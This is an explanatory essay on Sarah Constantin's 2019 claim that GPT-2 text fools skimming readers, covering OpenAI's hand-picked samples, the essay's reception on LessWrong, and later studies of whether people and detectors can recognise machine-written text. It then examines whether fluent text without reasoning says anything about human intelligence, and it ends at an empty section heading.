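# Sarah Constantin's 2019 Essay on GPT-2 and Skim-Reading: What It Claimed and How It Held Up

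## What the essay said about GPT-2 and inattentive readers

Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* is a short essay about machine-written text and the people who read it. She published it on 25 February 2019 on her blog Otium and on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eleven days earlier, the AI lab OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a human-written opening in the same style for about a page. Constantin observed that the results look normal to people who skim, but that people who concentrate notice they don't make sense. She then discussed human intelligence, deception and how people ought to read.

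### GPT-2 and its hand-picked samples

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. To generate text with it, someone supplies an opening, called the prompt. The model gives every possible next word a probability, a rule called the sampling method picks one, and the program adds that word to the text and repeats the process. For its published samples, OpenAI used top-k sampling, which picks from only the k most likely words at each step and so excludes unlikely words that could make a paragraph incoherent. No separate step checks whether a new sentence agrees with the last one, so the text is coherent only if the predictions are good enough.

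Constantin was responding to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, keeping only pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least a few upvotes there.

OpenAI did not release this model at first because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment, admitting that some other researchers could reproduce the work anyway. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released versions in stages over nine months, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in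 May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

When Constantin wrote, the public could run only the smallest version of GPT-2. Nearly everyone with an opinion about the largest had formed it from the samples OpenAI published, which OpenAI had chosen by hand. Constantin mentions this in her second paragraph ("cherry-picked, by their own admission"). OpenAI chose which prompts to show, and it sometimes ran a prompt many times before it got a continuation worth printing. It still thought the samples "not too unrepresentative." It estimated that about half of the attempts came out reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but said the model could do badly on technical or esoteric subjects.

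Constantin goes through eight of these samples. The table lists her first impression of each, the fault she found on a second reading, and the number of tries OpenAI reported.

| Sample | What it reads like to a skimmer | Tries | Fault Constantin names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicorns in the Andes | Science press release | 10 | The name, the horns, the ancestry |
| Stolen nuclear material | News story | 1 | None |
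| Miley Cyrus shoplifting | Celebrity gossip post | 2 | None |
| GPT-2 itself | OpenAI press release | 1 | "That is" joins two unrelated ideas |
| Legolas and Gimli | Fantasy novel | 1 | Morning mist clears and day turns to dusk |
| Causes of the Civil War | C-student's paper | 5 | None |
| Kennedy back from the dead | Politician's speech | 25 | Brain tissue from the chest, a tiny brain |
| Recycling is bad | Right-wing screed | 25 | None |

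### The unicorn story, read twice

Her main example is the unicorn story. A person wrote the prompt, in which scientists have found a herd of unicorns that speak perfect English in a remote valley in the Andes, so the talking unicorns are not GPT-2's mistake. GPT-2 wrote only the continuation.

The continuation has everything a reader would expect in a science press release. It names the new population and quotes Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, who goes on an expedition with companions. It then discusses the animals' origins cautiously, and near the end Pérez suggests that DNA could settle the matter. Someone who is skim-reading, taking in style, genre and key words without working out whether the sentences fit together, finds each of these elements about where they expect it.

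Constantin then reads with enough focus to check that each statement makes sense and agrees with the others. The scientist has named the animals "after their distinctive horn, Ovid's Unicorn", but Ovid was a Roman poet, and the name has nothing to do with a horn. One sentence later, the animals are "four-horned" instead of having one distinctive horn. Further down, some people believe that the creatures originated when a human and a unicorn met before human civilization, but this explanation of where unicorns come from assumes that one already existed.

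Readers need a little outside knowledge to catch the Ovid mistake, but they can catch the one about the horns just by remembering the previous sentence. That makes the horns an especially good example, and a bit embarrassing to miss. The story has other faults that Constantin doesn't mention. The unicorns are new to science, yet the next paragraph solves a mystery that is almost two centuries old. Their supposed ancestors are first a lost race of people and later a lost alien race.

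A shorter example is the sample in which John F. Kennedy, his brain rebuilt and installed in a robot, wins the presidency again. GPT-2 produced two paragraphs of serviceable speech, then switched to describing how the reconstruction worked. Constantin objects to its claims that a tissue sample came from around Kennedy's upper chest and that a human brain measures about one and a half cubic centimetres. Her objection to the size is stronger, since a real brain is several hundred times larger. A lenient reader could take the chest sample to be additional tissue, because the passage also mentions material from the original brain.

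### What she had to go on

Constantin's evidence is mostly her own reading. She writes that if she skims, the samples "all look totally normal", and she would not have noticed that a machine produced them. But she knew where they came from before she read them, so this is a guess, though probably a good one, about what she would have noticed had nobody told her.

She comes closest to a comparison when she discusses two other samples, which OpenAI printed without hand-picking in the technical paper that accompanied the announcement. She read one about Spanish history with interest and found it obviously absurd. Her eyes glazed over at one about video games, a subject she doesn't care about, and it looked "totally unobjectionable" to her. The reader and the model were the same in both cases but her attention differed, so this is some evidence that inattention makes GPT-2's mistakes harder to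 notice. She also suggests using GPT-2 text to test how attentive one is.

But people tend to know more about what interests them. The history sample lists Saladin's conquest of Jerusalem among the victories that drove the Muslims out of Spain. A reader who doesn't know that Saladin was a Muslim ruler won't see what is wrong with that, however closely they read. Someone who knew the inner workings of Pac-Man might have found the other sample, which is about that game, just as silly.

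Constantin also writes that she knows "a few people" who could find nothing weird or mistaken in the samples even when asked to look for flaws. She doesn't say how many people, which samples, or how long they looked. The anecdote supports her claim that generated text can fool people, but it complicates her claim that concentrating prevents this, because these people were trying to find flaws. They may have been unable to concentrate on request, or they may have concentrated and still missed the flaws, and Constantin doesn't say which.

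Constantin names no fault in four of the eight samples. Some of these do have faults. In the nuclear story, for example, the Energy Secretary promises "to secure the theft". But the Miley Cyrus text is mostly a list of clothes and a repeated photo caption, so there is very little in it to check for logical errors.

### Six claims

The essay moves quickly between what GPT-2 can do, what people are like and how readers should respond. Six of its claims can be checked against later evidence.

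1. **Skimmers do not notice generated text.** Constantin's way of putting it is that OpenAI had managed to pass "the Turing test against humans on autopilot". In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, a judge questions an unseen partner and tries to find out whether it is a machine. Her version is much weaker. The machine passes if a reader who is not concentrating takes its text for human text.
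2. **Focused reading exposes generated text, because the text makes no sense.**
3. **Convincing style needs no reasoning ability.** If human intelligence is the capacity to detect whether arguments make sense, a machine can lack it and still write something that fools an inattentive reader. Constantin draws here on the economist Robin Hanson, who uses "babbling" for talk produced mostly from which words tend to go together.
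4. **Explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning in 2019.** In a hypothesis she had put forward in 2017, machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition, while effortful attention, of which explicit reasoning seemed to her a part, was mostly out of its reach.
5. **Deception will become cheap, but readers may learn to notice their own inattention.** She calls the first effects of good text generators scary. She thinks the later ones might be good, if people get better at telling when they are reading on autopilot.
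6. **Readers should "default to null".** A passage you did not understand should leave your beliefs as if you had never read it.

The second claim could be expected to hold only while generated text contained nonsense, because that is how a focused reader exposes the unicorn story. How long that would last depended on when machine learning got better at reasoning, which Constantin did not forecast. She wrote of "current capabilities". The claim about skimmers does not depend on this weakness, since better text would be even harder for them to detect.

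### Reception

The essay was well received on LessWrong, where a moderator curated it, singling it out for readers' attention. The moderator explained that it had taught them something very important about their own mind: GPT-2's paragraphs seemed basically fine when skimmed.

Other readers had a different experience. One LessWrong commenter had noticed that the samples were off but had blamed a sloppy writer. This is a gap in the second claim, because a reader can spot a mistake without concluding that a machine made it. In the comments on Otium, Constantin suggested that GPT-2 wrote at about the level of the average post on Medium, a blogging platform. A reader asked for examples, finding GPT-2 "obviously internally incoherent" in a way that was rare even online. Several people there also disputed a remark in the essay that she could not tell from casual conversation how intelligent someone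 was. She partly conceded the point, writing, "I probably was assuming my experience was more universal than it is." Her concession was about conversation, but what she says about skimming also starts from one person's introspection.

On 6 September 2019, Skynet Today, an AI publication, reprinted Constantin's essay, and its editors wrote that it "equally holds" for the larger versions of GPT-2 then in the news. This was almost bound to be true, because the samples she had critiqued in February already came from the largest version, which OpenAI had still not released.

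The essay came up again in LessWrong's review of 2019, in which members nominated, discussed and voted on posts a year or so after they were published. One nominator said the core lesson had stuck as a reminder not to overestimate human intelligence when people aren't really paying attention. Another kept thinking about the title without being sure it was true. One participant said a post needed two nominations and a review to reach the vote, and the essay had them. The *2019 Review* reports that 88 people voted on 116 posts, and the essay is not in the top fifteen as ranked by the site's more established members. *Book Launch* (Pace, 2021) lists the contents of *The Engines of Cognition*, the set of books LessWrong made from the most upvoted posts, and the essay is not among them.

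The most useful response may have come from a LessWrong commenter who noted that the passage about the acquaintances made factual claims. The commenter wanted data but was unsure how to test the claims, since the answer would depend so much on who was asked. Constantin had suggested measuring whether people's ability to tell GPT-2's text from human text goes with the brain waves of concentration (beta) or those of relaxed wakefulness (alpha). The commenter liked that idea and also suggested the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Another reader wanted to know how many people the samples actually fooled.

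## Can readers tell, and does concentrating help?

Constantin claimed that people who skim don't notice generated text and that people who concentrate do. Most of the many experiments on this subject don't test either claim directly. Researchers usually show people a passage and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. That question makes the situation unlike skimming, because someone glancing through a gossip site isn't wondering what wrote it. Other experiments measure whether readers find a text credible, but a reader can know that a machine wrote an article and still believe it.

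In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to look for generated text. If they can't find it, they would presumably miss it while skimming too, which supports the claim about skimmers. Their failure also counts against the claim that focused reading exposes generated text, though how much depends on how hard they tried. Many of these experiments rely on crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for small payments and earn more per hour if they hurry.

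### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested whether people could tell excerpts from web pages from text written by the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Half the excerpts came from each source, so random guessing would score 50%. The raters saw a dozen or so words and guessed the source, then saw twice as much and guessed again, and so on until they had read the whole excerpt of perhaps 150 words.

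Crowdworkers scored about 50% even on the full excerpts. When they said they were sure, they chose "human" more than 70% of the time. The researchers then walked university students through ten examples as a group and tested them. The students scored 71.4% on the full excerpts, and the best of them scored 85% or more.

This is decent support for the claim about focused reading, as it applied to GPT-2. The text had faults, such as describing Atlanta as the information hub of the nation's capital, and some people could find them. But the students were still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and it's hard to say what made them better than the crowdworkers, because the two groups probably differed in education and motivation as well as in whether they had seen ten examples.

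The sampling method also affected how often generated text was detected. OpenAI had used top-k sampling for its published samples, and Ippolito and colleagues tested a version that chose each word from the 40 most likely. They compared it with unrestricted sampling and with nucleus sampling, which chooses from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to a set total (96% here). The table shows how often people and the best detector, a program trained for the task, classified the longest excerpts correctly.

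| Sampling method | People | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% |
| Unrestricted | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for software. Top-k sampling excludes unlikely words, so the text has fewer of the mistakes people notice but uses common words too often. A detector can measure that overuse, which people don't track as they read. Constantin was therefore reading text from the sampling method that fooled people best in this comparison, and OpenAI had hand-picked most of it.

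Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, the much larger model that OpenAI announced in 2020. They asked 780 crowdworkers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages, which were stories, local news or recipes of a little over 100 words. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

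Clark and colleagues also asked people to explain their answers, and discarded the work of those whose explanations were copied, vague or otherwise useless, which removed at least some of the people who weren't trying. In a sample of the explanations about GPT-3, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. One person, reading a story GPT-3 had written, thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son.

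Training readers to pay more attention to content improved their accuracy only slightly. Clark and colleagues gave 1,170 new participants a short training before the GPT-3 task: written advice, three practice texts with the answers explained, or three pairs of texts to compare. The practice texts worked best. After them, content made up 50% of the reasons people gave, twice the earlier share, but accuracy reached only 55%, a gain of about one right answer in twenty. A longer training might have done better. Still, the small gain suggests that a short GPT-3 passage often had no nonsense in it for a careful reader to find. Readers' reliance on style, which would be expected to make them miss nonsense, may therefore support Constantin less than it first appears to.

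In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether they believed hand-picked news stories that GPT-2 had written. In one group 72% found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Some readers noticed errors but explained them away, a reaction that the tests above can't show. The LessWrong commenter who blamed a sloppy writer for the oddities in some of the essay's examples did the same.

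### Why contradictions slip by

Psychologists knew long before GPT-2 that people overlook obvious errors. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described what is now called the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The illusion depends on the wrong name being close to the right one. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water, so readers miss the error, but they notice it if the question names Nixon instead.

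This is roughly the kind of mistake to expect from a language model. It picks words that are likely in the context, so even its wrong words tend to suit the subject. "Four-horned" fits a paragraph about strange unicorns and clashes only with the sentence before it.

The illusion counts against the claim that concentrating is enough. In experiments published in 1991, Lynne Reder and a colleague told people to watch for distorted questions, but people still missed many of them. The acquaintances of Constantin's who could find nothing wrong with GPT-2's samples may also have missed errors they were trying to find.

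A LessWrong commenter on the essay offered a related explanation. People don't notice a repeated "the" because the mind corrects it automatically. The commenter suggested that readers who skim a text that half contradicts itself similarly build a more consistent picture than the words support. On this account, skimmers do extract a meaning from the unicorn story, whereas Constantin thought they take in style and key words but not the content. The commenter's explanation would also account for why some readers in the credibility surveys could notice an error and still trust the article.

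The commenter had no experiment to back this up, only the comparison with typos. But the habit would make sense. Before language models, nearly every paragraph a person read came from someone who meant something by it, so a charitable guess about the meaning was usually right.

### Attention itself

None of these experiments included the obvious test of Constantin's idea, which is to assign readers at random to skim or read closely and compare how much generated text each group recognises. A few came near it by measuring attention, reading time or tiredness.

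In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024), Chein, Martinez and Barone gave 194 American adults under 35 a set of short news texts, half of them from ChatGPT. On average, participants correctly judged whether a text came from a human or ChatGPT 57% of the time. They also solved visual puzzles that measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and took a test of executive functioning that involved reporting the direction of one arrow while ignoring the arrows around it.

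Fluid intelligence strongly predicted who could tell the texts apart. Executive functioning did not, although accuracy on the arrow test came fairly close to significance (p = 0.07). It did predict success at a second task, picking the human-written comment from two social media comments shown side by side.

The arrow test measures selective attention, but this result is only weak evidence that attention doesn't matter much. The average score on the arrows was 94%, which leaves little room for differences between people, and someone who is good at arrows may still have skimmed the news. The result for fluid intelligence fits Constantin's view better, because it suggests that reasoning helps. Knowledge may help too, since people did better on general news (60%) than on science (54%). But these texts were only about 50 words long, so there wasn't much space for a contradiction.

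*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,438 judgments from 504 people about the origin of news fragments. Judgments that took 34 seconds or less were right 47.8% of the time, and slower ones 56.4%. This seems to fit Constantin's view that concentrating helps, but the readers chose their own pace, so slow readers may have differed from fast ones in other ways.

A worse problem is that nearly all of the judgments were of generated text, since the counts that Loth and colleagues give for each language model add up to 2,355. Anyone who answers "machine" more often on such a set will score higher, whether or not they can tell the difference, so the slower readers may have scored higher only because they were more suspicious.

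The evidence on fatigue has the same weakness and settles little about concentration. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) analysed 2,318 judgments from the same website. Accuracy improved over a reader's first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, as people increasingly answered "fake". This decline fits the essay's claim if tired readers concentrate less. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, and the paper also reports 1,054 participants who judged at least five fragments each, which would make more than 5,000 judgments. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth and colleagues found that accuracy about origin stayed near 56% as people went on, while their ability to spot fake news fell from 71.2% to 60.9%. Tiredness may make people worse at judging whether a story is true without affecting how well they judge who wrote it.

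Constantin's conjecture about brain waves appears to be untested. *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News* (2022) found no difference in people's brain activity when they read real and fake news articles. But that study was about false news, and it compared kinds of article, while Constantin wanted to know whether readers do better when they concentrate.

### What gives newer text away

The best evidence about focused reading comes from a very small group. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers $2 an article to judge whether a person or a language model had written nonfiction articles of up to about 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model had written a counterpart to each under the same headline. The freelancers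 had to highlight their clues and write a paragraph explaining every decision, which would have been difficult to do while skimming.

Four of the readers seldom or never used language models for writing. They labelled 56.7% of the generated articles as generated, but also 51.7% of the human-written ones, which is little better than guessing. Five others, who used language models for writing all the time, correctly identified 92.7% of the generated articles and mislabelled only 4% of the human-written ones.

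Those five went on to judge 300 articles in all. The AI text came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and in some rounds the researchers had paraphrased it or told the model to avoid the usual giveaways. The five readers' majority vote was wrong about one article.

Both groups had to read closely and explain their answers, but the inexperienced group still couldn't tell. They didn't realize this, and rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experienced group. So concentrating without practice barely helped. Nine people is a small sample, and Russell and colleagues looked for the last four experienced readers because the first had done so well. But the gap between the groups is very large, and all four of the later recruits did well too.

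The experienced readers noticed very different things from those Constantin noticed in 2019. Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, with words like "crucial" and "testament" as typical signs of a machine. Sentence structure came up in 36%, including the habit of listing exactly three things. They also mentioned grammar that was too perfect, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. Factual accuracy was not a significant clue, and none of them needed to find an error like a unicorn with a second horn.

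This reverses part of Constantin's essay, in which GPT-2 could fool skimmers because they read for style and key words. By 2024, much of the evidence that a text was generated was in its style and key words, at least for people who had seen enough generated text to know its patterns. This doesn't show that those people could have skimmed, because they wrote a paragraph about each article, and their comments became more detailed when they reached o1-pro, which they found harder.

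Clues of this sort can also go out of date. One of the five took slang and contractions as signs of a human author. That reader caught 86.7% of the plain GPT-4o articles, 16.7% of those from o1-pro, and none of those o1-pro had written to avoid detection. The other four made up for these misses, which is partly why the group did better than its members did individually. Newer models will leave different signs, so a reader who learned the signs in 2024 would have to keep learning new ones.

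Most people haven't learned them. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. Of 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. This somewhat understates what readers can do, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each had judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but because there were only two of them, the result didn't count as clearly above chance. Even so, ordinary readers' accuracy mostly falls between 50% and 60%, much as it did for GPT-2.

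Software now does far better than the average reader. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, from news to restaurant reviews. The generated passages came from models that were current in mid-2025. The best detector, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never missed generated text or flagged human writing, and it remained accurate when the researchers ran the text through a tool meant to disguise it. The other two commercial detectors did well on longer passages but were less reliable on very short or disguised ones, and Jabarian and Imas judged the fourth, an older open-source program, unsuitable for serious use. Russell and colleagues likewise found that Pangram roughly matched their five readers. Setting a detector to be stricter still means that it flags more human writing along with more generated text.

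### When nobody asks

All of these readers knew that a machine might have written the text. Constantin's claim is about skimmers who have no such warning, and a couple of recent experiments come closer to their situation.

One of the studies Ramos reviewed had people chat with a partner who was sometimes a human and sometimes a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, and those who didn't were right 52% of the time. The difference is striking, although only 21 women took part, and a suspicious person in a conversation can ask awkward questions, which a reader can't do.

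Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague, Molnar, ran a study closer to everyday reading. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI* describes how they showed AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people in the United States. They told some that a person had written the message, some that an AI had, and some that it could be either, and they told the rest nothing. People who believed that an AI had written the message thought the sender lazy and insincere, but those who were told nothing showed no sign of suspecting that an AI had written it.

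This supports the claim that readers don't notice generated text unprompted, and it suggests that skimming isn't the only reason. The participants had a message in front of them and a sender to judge, so they presumably read it, but they didn't wonder who wrote it. Molnar told PsyPost, in *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, that heavy users of generative AI were no more likely than others to suspect its use. The five freelancers, by contrast, were almost never wrong as a group, but they were a small sample of people who worked with generated writing constantly, and a short apology offers fewer clues than an article. Practice may also help people identify generated text when asked, without making them more likely to suspect it unprompted.

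*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) documents Amazon customers who, unprompted, accused particular books of being machine-written, though it's not clear how often they were right.

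## Does fluent text without reasoning show anything about human intelligence?

Whether people notice generated text is a question about reading. In her title, Constantin draws a conclusion about minds: humans who are not concentrating are not general intelligences. By general intelligence, people usually mean the ability to handle many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. She never sets out a step-by-step argument for the title, but her remarks fit together roughly like this:

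1. GPT-2 can't reason reliably.
2. Its text satisfies readers who aren't concentrating.
3. So satisfying those readers doesn't require reasoning.
4. People produce and take in much of their own talk in the same way, by association.
5. So people who aren't concentrating aren't using general intelligence.

Lines 1 to 3 make up her claim that a convincing style requires no reasoning ability. They are much better supported than lines 4 and 5, which are about people.

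### Grammar, sense and poetry

Claim 3 depends on separating two skills that usually go together. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call them formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, while functional competence is using the language in the world, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge and some idea of what other people think. They compare several programs' continuations of "The meaning of life is". A program typical of the mid-2010s made grammatical errors. GPT-2 was grammatical, but it wrote about "everything about being with people", and they couldn't tell what that meant. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were both grammatical and coherent. Constantin wrote at an unusual time, when models had largely learned to write grammatically but not to make sense.

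Mahowald and colleagues also argue that the two skills are separate in the human brain. The areas that respond to sentences don't respond to arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost nearly all their language can still play chess and do sums. But Constantin's claim needs examples of people who speak or write fluently without thinking, and these patients show the reverse. GPT-2 does produce fluent text without thinking, but it isn't a person. The brain evidence doesn't suggest that healthy speakers stop reasoning during small talk.

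Constantin suspected that GPT-2 was already good enough for the "free-associational" side of poetry. She thought its continuations of Allen Ginsberg's *Howl* sounded a lot like Ginsberg, though they didn't imply the same beliefs about the world. Poetry is a good place to look for fluency without reasoning, because readers don't expect each line to follow logically from the one before.

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, ran two experiments on GPT-2's poems. In the first, amateurs wrote poems that began with two given lines. The researchers trained a medium-sized GPT-2 further on professional poetry, had it continue the same lines, and chose which of its poems to use. Judges saw ten pairs, each with one human poem and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for telling them apart. They were right 50.2% of the time.

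The amateurs had spent only about 11 minutes on the whole task, so their poems set a low standard. For the second experiment, Köbis and Mossink used poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and the largest version of GPT-2. Some judges saw the GPT-2 poems that the researchers thought were best, and others saw GPT-2 poems drawn at random. On average, judges got 5.37 pairs out of ten right when the poems were hand-picked, which isn't clearly better than guessing, and 6.55 when they were random.

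These judges were trying to spot the machine and had money at stake, so they were harder to fool than someone skimming. GPT-2's randomly chosen poems still fooled them about a third of the time, which makes Constantin's suspicion look reasonable. But hand-picking affects her argument as well as the scores, because a person who discards failed attempts adds some reasoning of their own to the result. The same is true of OpenAI's samples, such as the Kennedy speech that took 25 tries. The randomly chosen poems are better evidence of what text without reasoning can do, and they fooled fewer people than the hand-picked ones.

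Readers also preferred the professionals' poems about 65% of the time, and knowing which poem was which made no real difference. Newer AI poems do better. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who hadn't been told who wrote a set of ten poems rated the AI-written ones 5.30 out of 7 and the human ones 4.18. They also took the AI's poems for human more often.

### Do people babble?

The idea that people talk by association comes from Robin Hanson, whose *Better Babblers* describes knowing how to write as knowing how words correlate. A writer has to know which word makes a good start, which second word goes best with it, which third word suits those two, and so on. Each step up is a higher "correlation order", and the same applies to larger units, such as what kind of sentence should follow another. A computer can learn the low orders from enough text, but low-order correlations don't fully capture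 what people know, because some of it comes from a "deep" structure of concepts.

After eighteen years as a professor, Hanson believes the median student learns mostly low-order correlations, meaning which words to use and which go together. When the right answer to an exam question differs from the one these associations suggest, most students get it wrong. He thinks simple correlations would also account for most polite conversation and most inspirational TED talks.

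Hanson gives no figures or sample question, but the cognitive reflection test works this way. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new questions modelled on it and gave them to people and to OpenAI's models. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave after 60 days, and respondents had to work out when the cave was half full. "Half" and "60" suggest 30 days, but the right answer is 59, because the colony doubles on the last day. People answered 38% of the questions correctly and gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time, so Hanson's view of students is plausible.

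GPT-2 failed differently. Its largest version replied that the colony would take 60 days to double in size. Like the other early models, it gave the tempting answer to fewer than 5% of the questions, mostly because it didn't understand them. This is good evidence that GPT-2 couldn't reason reliably, but it weakens the comparison with people. Someone who answers 30 days has to understand the question and then halve 60, which is shallow thinking but still much more than GPT-2 did.

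One of Hanson's own examples of babbling, asking someone "how is your mother's illness", has the same problem. The words are predictable, but the speaker has to remember whose mother is ill. A person who chose the sentence only because it is common in polite conversation would also say it to people whose mothers were well.

### Seeming bright

Constantin's own evidence comes from people she had met. She had interviewed job applicants who all struck her as bright, but most couldn't solve a simple maths problem. Those who solved it hadn't seemed any brighter than the rest. She had also taught schoolteachers who were terrible at formal mathematical reasoning, but she found them witty and engaging after hours.

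Some readers thought Constantin was missing something. One LessWrong commenter said that talking with someone for a few minutes almost always revealed a significant amount about their intelligence. Given nine people with IQs spread evenly from 70 to 130, the commenter expected to put most of them in the correct half.

The evidence is mixed. For *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, researchers filmed 600 people in 15 short episodes each, and judges' impressions of their intelligence strongly predicted their test scores. But *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a study in which acquaintances' ratings correlated only 0.29 with measured intelligence. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, someone that accurate would pick the more intelligent of two acquaintances about 59% of the time. Constantin went too far if she meant that conversation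 reveals nothing about intelligence, though it may well reveal little. Her applicants were probably also hard to judge, because people who reach an interview tend to be more alike than the commenter's nine.

Even if she was right about the applicants, they may have been reasoning throughout the interview, since they had to work out what she wanted to learn from each question and which part of their experience would impress her. Their failure at maths shows that people can make a good impression without being good at maths, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in the title.

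Failing to notice that a text lacks reasoning doesn't show that the reader can't reason. Constantin thought she would have missed the faults when skimming, but she found them when she concentrated. In her defence, the two abilities are somewhat related. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* summarises research on sentences that sound deep but mean nothing, such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". People who find them highly meaningful tend to be less reflective, intelligent and numerate. Chein and colleagues also found that fluid intelligence predicted who could recognise ChatGPT's news texts. But these studies compare different people, while her essay's title is about what happens to anyone whose attention drifts.

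### A passing state and a lasting ability

Another LessWrong commenter called the title a category error. People drift in and out of concentration, whereas general intelligence is an overall capacity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) likewise defines it as an ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. People keep abilities while they aren't using them, so a chess player who is asleep still knows how to play chess.

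Taken literally, then, the title is false. A kinder reading is that people who aren't concentrating aren't *using* their general intelligence. Constantin's earlier post, *distinctions in types of thought* (2017), gives a basis for this reading. It separates effortless activity, such as finding your way around your own house, from effortful attention, which people need to learn something new or solve a problem on paper. Explicit, systematic thought usually involves effortful attention and takes up even less of the day. She quotes the psychologist William James, who held that nobody can sustain voluntary attention for more than a few seconds at a time, so people have to keep renewing it. If general intelligence consists of this kind of thinking, people use it only now and then.

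But Constantin's account of effortless activity makes it look rather intelligent. It includes playing a familiar piano piece with complete focus and, for a fluent speaker, noticing a grammatical mistake without trying. Much of what lets people handle so many different situations is effortless. People can also start thinking deliberately when something seems wrong. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman admits that he sometimes thinks in a shallow way and tries to "autocomplete" an answer, which he distinguishes from logical reasoning. He can presumably reason logically when he needs to, whereas GPT-2 had no other way of thinking to switch to.

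### Machines that reason

Constantin hypothesized that machine learning could do effortless thinking but generally not effortful thinking. This was a fair description of GPT-2. In 2017 she had given a reason to expect machines to have difficulty with reasoning: in people, it seems to depend on awareness, and the programs of the time weren't aware. But she said she wasn't claiming that machines would never think as people do.

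Language models got better at maths questions without anyone first solving the problem of awareness. A model produces each word in a single pass through its network, which looks like effortless thinking. But each pass takes in all the text so far, including what the model has just written. If it writes down the first step of a solution, it can use that step to work out the next one, much as a person uses a notepad. Hagendorff and colleagues found that a late version of GPT-3 answered 5% of the maths questions correctly, and 28% when they told it to use algebra and it wrote out its steps. ChatGPT, which usually wrote out steps without being told, scored 59% with the GPT-3.5 model and 96% with GPT-4, compared with 38% for people.

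Developers then began to train models for this directly. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example.

GPT-4 still got 88% right when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer, so writing out steps doesn't fully explain its success. This suggests that effortless prediction and reasoning aren't as separate as Constantin supposed. Scott Alexander had proposed something closer to this in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, published the week after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He argued that a program can't model language without also modelling the world, and that the brain is a prediction machine too. GPT-2's story about Legolas and Gimli, which is inconsistent about whether there are one or two Rings,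 reminded him of a dream. One explanation he offered was that bad prediction machines sound like that. If so, GPT-2 needed to get better at prediction rather than gain a separate faculty. Later models fit this view fairly well, although the special training in reasoning helped too.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The problems were new, so the models had no solutions to copy, and they had to write out full proofs. This makes it harder to argue that these models only recognise patterns in other people's reasoning.

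Claim 3 still holds, because it requires only one program that could write convincingly but couldn't reason, and GPT-2 was one. But readers can no longer safely conclude, as they could in 2019, that a fluent passage has no reliable reasoning behind it just because a language model wrote it.

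## Deception, the spread of AI-written text, and the advice to readers

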